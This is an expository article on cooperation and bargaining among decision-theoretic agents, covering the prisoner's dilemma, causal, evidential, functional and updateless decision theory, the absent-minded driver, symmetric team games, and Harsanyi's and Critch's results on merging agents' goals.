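# Bargaining and cooperation among distinct decision-theoretic agents

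## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but is unsure about the world. Game theory studies situations in which several agents choose and the result for each depends on what the others do. In both fields, an agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. A utility function describes the goal by assigning a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that faces uncertainty picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

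Some agents have to make decisions in more than one place or at more than one time. A program can run on two machines that cannot communicate, and a person who makes a plan on Monday has to act on it on Friday. Such an agent can coordinate its decisions by choosing one policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might receive, and following it every time it acts. Researchers have tried to extend this method to agents that run different programs and have different goals. The first question is whether the method works for distinct agents at all. The second is what agents with different goals agree on when each reasons about how the other decides. Answering yes to the first would not settle the second, because agents that can reach an agreement may still have several to choose from.

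### What counts as one agent

Copies are physically separate, and so, in a way, are a person's earlier and later selves, so "one agent" needs a definition. A decision point is any place and time at which something selects an action. Two decision points belong to one agent if they share a decision procedure (the algorithm that turns beliefs, goals and observations into an action) and a utility function. The idea behind this definition comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which Wei Dai asked the reader to take the standpoint of an algorithm S and regard the universe as a larger program that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps many times. S returns the same output everywhere a given input occurs, so a single choice of output determines the action at all those places.

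Earlier and later selves fit the definition as long as their goals stay the same. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats the relevant theories as a matter of "cooperating with your past self". But goals often change. A person may prefer 200 dollars in a year and a week to 100 dollars in a year, but take the 100 dollars once the year has passed. The earlier and later selves rank the same two outcomes differently, so under this definition they are two agents.

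Sharing a program and sharing a goal are therefore separate matters, which gives four cases.

Copies that serve a single goal have identical interests. For example, two instances of the same robot software might search a collapsed building from opposite ends, each counting a survivor found by the other as its own success. These two instances are one agent in the sense above.

If one of the robots is replaced with another manufacturer's model that has the same aim, the robots run different programs and share only the goal. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, where all players assign the same utility to every outcome. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (UDT is a decision theory explained below) observes that in any such game the players can all follow the policy that is best for the team, and that none of them could then gain by departing from it. The post concludes that a player can adopt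 this method unilaterally. That seems a little hasty, because two joint plans may be equally good. One robot could take the left half of the building and the other the right, or the reverse, so two different programs may settle on different plans and search the same half twice, even though they want the same thing.

Selfish copies run the same program, but each wants a good result for itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is identical, and each can give up one unit of utility so that the other gains two. Neither places any value on the other's payoff. Their code is the same, including whatever line amounts to "maximise my payoff", but "my" refers to a different agent in each copy. Philosophers call such goals indexical.

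Strangers share neither a program nor a goal. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of humans playing against a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that values only the number of paperclips. The machine cares as little about human deaths as people care about paperclips. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they have something to agree on.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a bargaining problem

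Selfish copies and strangers both face a conflict of interest, and the standard model of it is the prisoner's dilemma. A convenient version comes from *Cooperative Oracles Nonexploited Bargaining*, a post in a series that Scott Garrabrant (2017) opened with *Cooperative Oracles*. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, and their utilities are

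U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q.

In words, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If both players act with certainty, four outcomes are possible, with player 1's utility written first:

| | Player 2 cooperates (q = 1) | Player 2 defects (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates (p = 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Player 1 defects (p = 0) | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

Soares and Fallenstein's selfish copies play the same game with 1 added to every number, which changes nothing about what the players prefer.

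A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has exactly one, p = q = 0. In the formula for U1, player 1 does not control the term 2q, and the term −p is largest when p is zero. Player 1 therefore does best to defect whatever q is, and by the same argument player 2 does best to defect whatever p is. A player who cooperates with positive probability can always gain by lowering that probability. From (1, 1), for instance, player 1 gains 0.1 by lowering p to 0.9, and player 2 loses 0.2. Both players get 0 at the equilibrium, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

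The usual moral of the prisoner's dilemma is that individual and group rationality conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that the players need not be self-interested, which matters for strangers. Members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, even charitable ones, may each achieve less than if they had not pursued those goals individually.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better for one player and at least as good for everyone else. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since mutual cooperation, at (1, 1), is better for both players. Mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal, but so are many other outcomes, which creates a problem when the players have different goals. Any outcome in which at least one player cooperates with certainty is Pareto optimal. This includes even the lopsided (2, −1), because any change that helps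 the player who gets −1 hurts the player who gets 2.

A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility combinations that the players could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree. In this game the reachable combinations fill a parallelogram with the four outcomes in the table as its corners. If players who fail to agree both defect, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Neither player has reason to accept less than that, which rules out the extremes. If p = 1, player 1 needs q to be at least one half to get at least 0, and at exactly one half the utilities are (0, 1.5). By symmetry, the other limit is (1.5, 0). A continuous line of Pareto optimal agreements runs from (0, 1.5) through (1, 1) to (1.5, 0), and each is at least as good for both players as no agreement. Player 2 prefers the first end of the line and player 1 the second.

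For selfish copies, the symmetry of the game may make (1, 1) the obvious choice. Strangers have less reason to choose it, because a utility function fixes an agent's preferences but not the size of its units. Doubling all of player 1's numbers would describe the same player but destroy the visible symmetry. Game theorists have proposed several rules, called bargaining solutions, for picking a point on the line, and they do not all give the same point. The choice of disagreement point is also open to dispute, since a player who can make threats may be able to move it.

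### Four theories of how to decide

Whether agents can reach that line depends on how each evaluates its own actions. Newcomb's problem is the standard case for telling the theories apart. A player faces a clear box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

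Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice cannot change what is in the box. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more, whatever probability the player assigns to the million being there, so a CDT agent takes both. The same reasoning applies in the prisoner's dilemma. With q held fixed, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from cooperating and 2q from defecting, so a CDT agent defects. CDT fits easily with ordinary game theory because the test for a Nash equilibrium also changes one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed.

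Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by the outcomes an agent should expect given that it takes that action. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected value of taking the opaque box alone is 990,000 dollars and that of taking both is 11,000, so an EDT agent takes only the opaque box. The standard objection, which Soares and Fallenstein repeat, is that EDT leads agents to "manage the news" by accepting losses to take actions that correlate with good outcomes but do not cause them.

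Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rates an action by what follows if the agent's decision function returns it. In Newcomb's problem, the function runs in the player's head and, in effect, ran earlier in the predictor's model of the player, so both runs must give the same answer. An FDT agent therefore compares a world in which the function returns "one box" and the million is there with a world in which it returns "both boxes" and the million is missing, and it takes one box. Unlike EDT, FDT ignores correlations that do not arise through the decision function.

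Updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, is the theory that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor inserts the million only if it expects the player to leave the 1,000 dollars behind on seeing a full box. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice can't tell it anything more about what they contain. A UDT agent compares policies as they looked before it saw the boxes. Agents with the policy of leaving the 1,000 dollars find a million, while agents with the policy of taking everything almost always find an empty box, so the UDT agent leaves the 1,000 dollars.

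Many philosophers think that this is a mistake. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls taking both boxes the rational choice in such a case, since the player is then guaranteed 1,000 dollars more, but grants that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up a millionaire. The two sides disagree about how to measure rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares look at how well a pattern of behaviour serves the agents who have it, while their critics look at what an agent can still gain from the position it is in. Nobody has settled this, and the same dispute applies to the arguments for cooperation between separate agents.

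### Logical uncertainty and the open problem

FDT and UDT both require an agent to know what follows if its own algorithm returns one answer rather than another. This is easy when the other agent is an exact copy. Wei Dai's 2009 post also lists looser relations to a program S: a different program that always gives the same output as S, one that returns only the first bit of S's output, and one that agrees with S on some inputs and differs on the rest. Most pairs of distinct agents would fall somewhere on this scale, and an agent will seldom know where.

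An agent can be uncertain about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not computed. This is called logical uncertainty. For example, the ten-billionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but hardly anyone knows it. The output of a given program on a given input is also such a fact, so an agent may have another agent's complete source code and still be unsure how it will act. If each tries to find out by simulating the other, the simulations may never finish. Ordinary probability theory is of little help because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Wei Dai left the problem open in 2009 and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the probabilities.

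In an early discussion of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai claimed that it seemed to remove every conflict between earlier plans and later choices in single-agent problems, but that what UDT agents do in multi-player games was still an open problem. A reader objected that in game theory the ordinary conflicts of this kind all involve several agents, so the open problem covered most of the subject. Dai replied with a game in which A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A, which would leave B worse off too. If A can predict B, then B benefits from a policy of punishing cheating, because it deters A. But A can reason in the same way and adopt a policy of cheating no matter what it predicts, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in punishing. "Never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are both Nash equilibria, and A and B cannot tell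 which one they are in just by choosing the best policy in advance.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* goes further, arguing that the concept of UDT makes real sense only where there is a single agent and no logical uncertainty. If so, the gap would be more than unfinished mathematics. Wei Dai's own later list of difficulties, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, includes game theory, indexical goals and the question of how people, who cannot read their own source code, should reason about logical correlations with others. He described most of these as wide open and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

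One researcher disputed this in the comments, citing unpublished work on learning agents that start by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until they reach something they can secure together. The researcher first claimed that such agents converge to Pareto optimal outcomes in general, but withdrew that claim during the exchange because two agents that lower their demands at very different speeds may end in mutual defection. The researcher's narrower claim is that two very similar agents of this kind end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

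## How one agent coordinates its own decisions

An agent whose decision points share a program and a goal has no conflict of interest with itself, but it can still fail to coordinate. Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now known as UDT1, fails in some very simple games. He fixed this in UDT1.1 by having the agent choose a whole policy at once.

### From single outputs to whole policies

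In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister states both versions formally. The agent is an algorithm that receives an input X and returns an output Y. It has a list of programs that describe ways the world might be, some of which run the algorithm as a subroutine. A history E is a full record of how every program on the list runs, and a utility function U assigns a number to each history. The "mathematical intuition" M, which Dai assumed because he lacked a theory of logical uncertainty, gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that history E comes about if the algorithm returns Y on input X.

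When UDT1 receives an input X, it computes the expected utility of every possible output,

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E),

and returns the output with the highest value. The formula has no step in which the agent updates, that is, discards the worlds that do not fit what it has seen. In many problems it acts as if it had updated anyway. Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. Its best answer is the number of red balls left divided by the number of all balls left, just as ordinary probability theory would have it. What the agent answers after one sequence of draws has no effect on its score after another, so it can ignore the sequences that did not happen.

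Problems arise when the outputs on different inputs affect one another. In a game that Dai devised, two copies of the agent receive 1 and 2 as inputs, and each returns A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize their total winnings.

The copy with label 1 has to work out what happens if it returns A, which depends on what the same code returns on input 2. If M treats the two copies' outputs as always identical, A and B are both worth nothing. If M treats the other copy's output as a coin toss, A and B are both worth 10 dollars in expectation. The options tie in either case, so an algorithm that breaks ties alphabetically will return A on both inputs, and the copies will win nothing.

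A defender of UDT1 could choose the mathematical intuition M by hand, so that it associates winning with output A on input 1 and with output B on input 2. McAllister's definition allows this because Dai never specified how M works. But whoever writes such an M has already decided what each copy should do, and the algorithm only outputs that decision.

UDT1.1 makes that decision itself. It considers every map f from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy, and M(f, E) is now the probability that history E comes about if the algorithm follows f. It computes

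EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

for each map, takes the map f* with the highest value, and on input X returns f*(X). None of the calculation before the last step depends on X, so the algorithm can do it once and remember the result. Dai's game has four maps:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |
| B | B | 0 |

Two maps still tie for first place, but both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they arrive at the same f*. One then looks up the entry for 1 and the other the entry for 2.

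LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example where UDT1 can go wrong even without a tie. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of 10 or 20 dollars. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose a UDT1 agent thinks its counterpart is 80 per cent likely to choose 10, whatever the agent chooses. Then choosing 10 has an expected value of 8 dollars and choosing 20 only 4, so the agent chooses 10. The counterpart reasons the same way and also chooses 10, so the pessimistic belief turns out to be true. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies and always chooses 20.

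However, the number of maps UDT1.1 must search grows quickly with the number of possible inputs. With two outputs and 20 possible inputs, it must search more than a million. UDT1.1 is therefore better understood as a definition of the right answer than as a procedure for finding it.

### The absent-minded driver

The copies in Dai's game can divide a task because their inputs differ, but an agent that receives the same input at every decision point can't. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. The forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* uses a version from a later paper of the same name. A motorist comes to an intersection where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to a second intersection. There he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue to the end of the road for 1. The two intersections look the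 same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he continues whenever he comes to an intersection. He ends up with 1 if he continues twice, which has probability p², and with 4 if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p). His expected utility is

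p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected utility is 4/3. To express the policy as a map from inputs to outputs, the driver could roll a die at each intersection and treat the number as part of what he observes. Under one optimal map, he exits on a 1 or a 2 and continues on any other number.

Piccione and Rubinstein claimed that this plan conflicts with what the driver will want when he reaches an intersection. Here is one way to produce the conflict. A driver who follows the plan reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so when he finds himself at an intersection, he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now picks a new probability q of continuing, to use from here on. He expects 4q − 3q² if he is at the first intersection and 4 − 3q if he is at the second. The average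 of these, weighted by 3/5 and 2/5, is highest at q = 1/3. Yet a driver who uses 1/3 throughout averages only 1, against 4/3 for the original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which gave the forum post its title, that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. They argue that a driver at an intersection controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. If he follows the plan at the other intersection and continues now, he expects 2 from the first intersection (a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of 4) and 1 from the second. Weighted by the probabilities of being at each, 3/5 and 2/5, this comes to 8/5. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also comes to 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In the faulty calculation, he could change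 his behaviour at both intersections, but the probability of being at the first stayed fixed at 3/5, even though it depended on his old behaviour.

This is the test for a Nash equilibrium, applied to a single person. The driver at one intersection and the driver at the other are like two players with the same payoff, and neither can gain by changing his strategy alone.

### Ten people and a charity

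A forum user called Psy-Kosh posed a similar problem for ten separate people, who all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. An organiser tosses a fair coin, then randomly picks nine of them to be deciders if it lands tails, or one if it lands heads. Each decider learns only that they are a decider, and must answer "yea" or "nay" without talking to anyone. If all deciders answer "yea", the charity gets 1,000 dollars on tails and 100 on heads. If all answer "nay", it gets 700 dollars either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

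Before the toss, a policy of "yea" is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550 dollars and a policy of "nay" is worth 700, so the group should agree on "nay". Someone who then learns that she is a decider gives tails a probability of 90 per cent, because she was nine times as likely to be a decider on tails as on heads. If she assumes that the other deciders will answer as she does, "yea" is now worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910 dollars, and "nay" is still worth 700. Every decider can reason this way, whichever way the coin landed, and if they all act on it the charity receives 550 dollars on average.

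Psy-Kosh's problem grew out of a puzzle about copies of one mind. People class such puzzles under anthropics, the study of what one can infer from one's own existence as an observer. *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) uses the problem to argue that these paradoxes are about probability in general. The problem involves no copying, and 90 per cent is a good estimate of the probability that the coin landed tails. The decider's mistake is to multiply that estimate by the full payoff. On tails there are nine deciders, and each counts the whole 1,000 dollars as the result of her own answer.

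To see this, suppose the organiser picks one decider at random and counts only that person's answer. A decider who learns that she was picked must consider that this was certain if the coin landed heads but had only a one in nine chance if it landed tails. This cancels the evidence for tails that she got from being a decider, so the probability of tails returns to 50 per cent and "yea" is again worth 550 dollars.

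UDT1.1 avoids the mistake because it evaluates the policy "answer nay if you are a decider" using its beliefs from before the toss, and keeps following it whatever it observes. Fixing a policy this way can lead to bad decisions when the agent's early beliefs were poor, but here everyone knows the odds from the start.

### Players that are not copies

The ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem have different minds but share a goal. Vladimir Slepnev, in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, argued that the method requires only this. No player can gain by departing from the joint policy that gives the players their highest common expected utility, because the others would gain as well, and the policy would not have been the best. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, trace the point to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the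 economics of teams.

Slepnev's own contribution was to use it to justify UDT. To apply the usual versions of the theory to a game with other people, an agent would need to prove detailed theorems about their minds, so for years Slepnev had told people that UDT was useless in real life. His new rule does not refer to the agent's own code. If all players have the same utility function, the agent should follow the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the most, however its beliefs change during the game. The other players need only be reasonably rational, since none of them has a motive to cheat.

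A reader of the post pointed out that the argument shows less than that. In Psy-Kosh's problem, if a decider expects the others to answer "yea", joining them yields an expected 910 dollars. If she answers "nay", the charity gets nothing on tails and 700 dollars on heads, an expected 70 dollars. "Everyone answers yea" is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. The reader suggested saying that players are justified in assuming that the others use UDT, rather than that they don't have to assume it. Slepnev agreed with this wording and admitted that he kept changing his mind about the whole idea.

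Slepnev also proposed extending the rule to some games in which the players' utility functions differ. He suggested that it applies whenever some group of players can jointly secure the highest expected utility that each of them could possibly get. The stag hunt meets this condition. In one version, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 whatever the other does. A stag is worth 3 to each if both hunt it, and nothing to someone who hunts it alone. Each hunter cares only about his own dinner, but both get their highest possible payoff by hunting stag together.

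In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best outcome is the other's worst, so the rule gives no recommendation. Slepnev saw this as a sanity check, because a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma needs some protection against being cheated, and his rule provides none. He found it a bit worrying that the rule doesn't cover even a perfectly symmetric prisoner's dilemma, and thought that case might be best left to a theory of bargaining.

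The main objection in the comments was that an equilibrium can be poor. Two hunters who both go after hares are also in equilibrium, since neither can catch a stag alone, but each gets 2 instead of 3. A player who only makes the best unilateral decision may end up there, so the commenter thought Slepnev had justified something closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1. Slepnev answered that his rule picks the best equilibrium and that the extended version solves the stag hunt. Like every decision theory, it needs some way of breaking ties.

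That answer holds for players who know they all follow the rule. A hunter who is unsure of his partner should hunt stag only if he thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do so, because 3 times that probability must exceed the 2 he gets from a hare. Ties are also a bigger problem for distinct players than Slepnev allowed, because different programs, like those of the two makes of search robot, may break them differently.

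The commenter replied that UDT1.1 only broke ties, in the sense of choosing among equilibria. Slepnev disagreed and described two games. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the first game, Alice and Bob each win 100 dollars if both press button 1, 200 dollars if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has two obvious equilibria, one better than the other, yet UDT1 can handle it. Slepnev had in mind a strict version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove. Because Alice and Bob receive the same input, UDT1 can prove that if everyone with this input presses button 2, each wins 200 dollars.

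In the second game, the experimenter tells Alice and Bob each which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they get nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, but the strict version of UDT1 cannot reach it. Suppose Alice is told to press button 1. She can ask what follows if everyone with that instruction obeys, but the payoff also depends on Bob, who may have received the other instruction. UDT1.1 can evaluate the map "press whichever button the experimenter names" and prove that it yields $500. Slepnev concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable, and that choosing among them is a separate problem.

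The commenter had some reason to find the second game less convincing, because obeying pays more whatever the other player does. If the other player obeys, obeying earns 500 dollars and disobeying earns 100. If the other player disobeys, obeying earns 100 dollars and disobeying earns nothing. An agent that works with probabilities, as in McAllister's definition, would disobey only if it believed that its own obedience made the other player less likely to obey. Dai's game with the outputs A and B is better evidence for UDT1.1, since neither output is better in itself. Slepnev also mentioned a version of Dai's game that the strict UDT1 still can't solve, even though both players prefer the same winning combination and so have no tie to break.

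The two also disagreed about other kinds of games. The commenter hoped that cooperative oracles, devices that would steer agents towards better equilibria, could extend policy selection to players with different goals. Slepnev thought that game theory would never reduce to decision theory, and that attempts to reduce it would produce "a zoo of solutions" with no single best one. He preferred to separate the problems that decision theory can handle from those it can't, and he put the prisoner's dilemma in the second group.

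### Teams that follow one policy

A team has to find its best policy, but in a large game it can't check every combination of policies. It may have to start from some policy and make small changes that improve it until no small change helps. The result is a local optimum, which may be much worse than the best policy. Emmons and colleagues studied what good properties a local optimum still has when all the players use the same policy.

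Emmons and colleagues study common-payoff games with some symmetry, meaning that certain players can trade places without changing the payoffs. In a symmetric policy, these players follow the same strategy, which may be randomised. They prove that a symmetric policy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change that keeps these players' strategies identical would raise the common payoff. This means that no single player can raise the payoff by changing only their own strategy, even if the change is large.

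To see why, suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. Let all the players who can trade places with this one shift a tiny probability, ε, towards that action. The chance that exactly one of them ends up acting differently is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, nearly all of the effect comes from cases in which one player switches, and in those the team gains on average. A small symmetric change would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could. The same argument applies to the absent-minded driver's plan, since a single-player game with imperfect memory can be read as a team game in which all players must use one strategy.

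The theorem protects a team against departures by one player at a time. It doesn't mean that the policy is a good one. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, that serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one:

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
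|---|---|---|
| Auto drives home | 1 | 2 |
| Auto drives to work | 2 | 1 |

If the taxis must use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, for an average of 1.5. If Auto tosses a coin, Mobile averages 1.5 whatever it does, so neither can raise the average alone. Together they could get 2 if one drove home and the other drove to work.

The coin-tossing policy is also unstable. If Auto drifts to a 51 per cent chance of driving to work, Mobile is no longer indifferent and should always drive home. A second theorem shows that a locally optimal symmetric policy withstands small joint changes that treat the players differently if and only if it involves no randomising. The theorem excludes certain degenerate games, in which too many of the players' choices make no difference.

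A stable policy need not be the best one either. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They get 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. If all ten follow the same strategy, their best chance of reaching the second outcome is for each to choose b with probability one-tenth and c otherwise, which succeeds only about 39 per cent of the time. They do better if they all choose a, and no small joint change improves on that.

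To find out how common unstable policies are, Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric common-payoff games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. They searched each game 20 times for the best symmetric policy, using a standard optimisation method for half the searches and a model of how strategies spread through a population for the rest. When the payoffs were random, the best policy they found involved randomising, and so was unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size of the game. In games built to give the highest payoffs when everyone chooses the same action, it was always stable. How often real teams would face this problem depends on which kind of game theirs resembles, which cannot be determined from this experiment. Emmons and colleagues left out the prisoner's dilemma because turning it into a common-payoff game would destroy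 its essential structure, so their method excludes it for much the same reason Slepnev's does.

Copies can solve the taxis' problem if they receive different inputs. If one taxi is labelled 1 and the other 2, UDT1.1 can choose the policy that sends taxi 1 home and taxi 2 to work, and the team gets a payoff of 2 without randomising. Both taxis still follow the same policy. This works even if the taxis differ in type or starting place, as long as the programmer writes one set of instructions before knowing which taxi will have which role, and each taxi is equally likely to have any role. Emmons and colleagues compare the programmer's position to the veil of ignorance, John Rawls and John Harsanyi's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Choosing instructions from behind the veil is a symmetric game, even though the situation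 that follows may be very asymmetric.

The results also hold approximately when the players' goals differ slightly. If the players' payoffs from each outcome differ by at most some small amount, a symmetric local optimum is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a constant times that amount by departing from it. But the constant depends on the game, so the guarantee may be weak, and it is of little use in a prisoner's dilemma, where the players' payoffs from a single outcome are as far apart as 2 and −1.

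Emmons and colleagues extend the first theorem to several teams, each with its own common payoff, such as competing taxi companies. If the companies are in equilibrium with one another and each uses a symmetric policy for its fleet, no individual taxi can raise its company's payoff by departing from that policy. Mutual defection can be such an equilibrium, so two companies with perfectly coordinated fleets may still defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

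## Treating distinct agents as a single agent

Two taxi companies in a prisoner's dilemma could avoid mutual defection by merging. The merged company would have one goal and could choose one policy for both fleets, as UDT1.1 does for an agent's copies. Any group of agents could in principle form a single agent first and then let it choose a policy. But they would have to agree on the new agent's goal, and they would need some reason to keep obeying it.

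### A weighted sum of goals

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that narrows down what a merged agent can want. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of individuals and a finite set of outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The theorem's conditions are that every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group also ranks them by the expected value of some utility function, and that the group respects unanimity. This last condition means that if every individual finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers A, the group does too. The group's utility function must then have the form

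W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

with a positive weight for each individual.

The argument starts from the list of expected utilities that each lottery gives the individuals. If two lotteries have the same list, every individual is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides which of two lotteries takes place, each individual's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is the group's. The same holds for any other odds. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights are positive because the group must share an individual's preference when nobody opposes it.

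*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more. The post mentions that Harsanyi's original condition was weaker, requiring only that the group be indifferent whenever every individual was. This still produces a weighted sum, but it allows negative weights, and a group that gave one member a negative weight would try to harm him.

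In the prisoner's dilemma, let w be player 1's weight and 1 − w player 2's. The merged agent controls both p and q, the players' probabilities of cooperating, and maximises

w(2q − p) + (1 − w)(2p − q) = (2 − 3w)p + (3w − 1)q.

If w lies between 1/3 and 2/3, both brackets are positive, so the agent sets p and q to 1 and each player gets 1. If w is above 2/3, the first bracket is negative, and the agent makes player 1 defect while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then gets −1, less than the 0 from mutual defection, and so would refuse to merge on those terms. At exactly 1/3, the agent is indifferent to the value of q, and so to all the agreements from (−1, 2) to (1, 1). Players who wanted a particular agreement in that range, such as (0, 1.5), would have to give the agent a tie-breaking rule as well as weights.

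The theorem does not determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the original version lets some people count for more than others, and that equal weights require a further assumption. Harsanyi thought he needed no further ethical assumption, and concluded that a rational person's impersonal preferences follow the average of everyone's utilities. But doubling all of player 1's utilities would double her influence on the average without changing her preferences. Greaves's formula has no weights because a suitable choice of units for each individual can absorb them. Strangers without a common unit have to bargain over the weights, so merging moves their bargaining problem to an earlier stage.

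Harsanyi offered his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Amartya Sen replied that the theorem was hardly relevant to ethics. In Greaves's account, Sen and John Weymark held that utilities in decision theory represent preferences between lotteries and need not measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Agents that merge for their own advantage can ignore this dispute because they only need a rule they all accept.

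Doubts about the conditions matter more to them. Suppose two people want the same indivisible object and the group gives them equal weight. Giving it to either person has the same value, and so does tossing a coin. The group therefore cannot strictly prefer the coin toss, even if it seems fairer, which is why the economist Peter Diamond objected to the theorem. Critics have also questioned the unanimity condition. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that a group should defer to its members' tastes but not to their beliefs about facts.

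### Parties with different beliefs

Agents negotiating a merger may not accept that last point, because each will judge the terms by its own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what follows if it does. He considers two players who could build one machine to act for both of them. They may disagree about how the world works as well as about what they want. Each judges a policy for the machine by their own beliefs. Critch shows that a policy that is Pareto optimal on this basis maximises

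w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some pair of weights, where E₁ is an expectation calculated with player 1's beliefs and E₂ one calculated with player 2's.

This formula ranks whole policies before the machine has observed anything. Critch's main result describes how the machine must act later. After a series of observations o, it must choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

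where P₁(o) is the probability that player 1's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the machine had done so far. Each player's weight is thus multiplied by the probability that player gave to what the machine observed.

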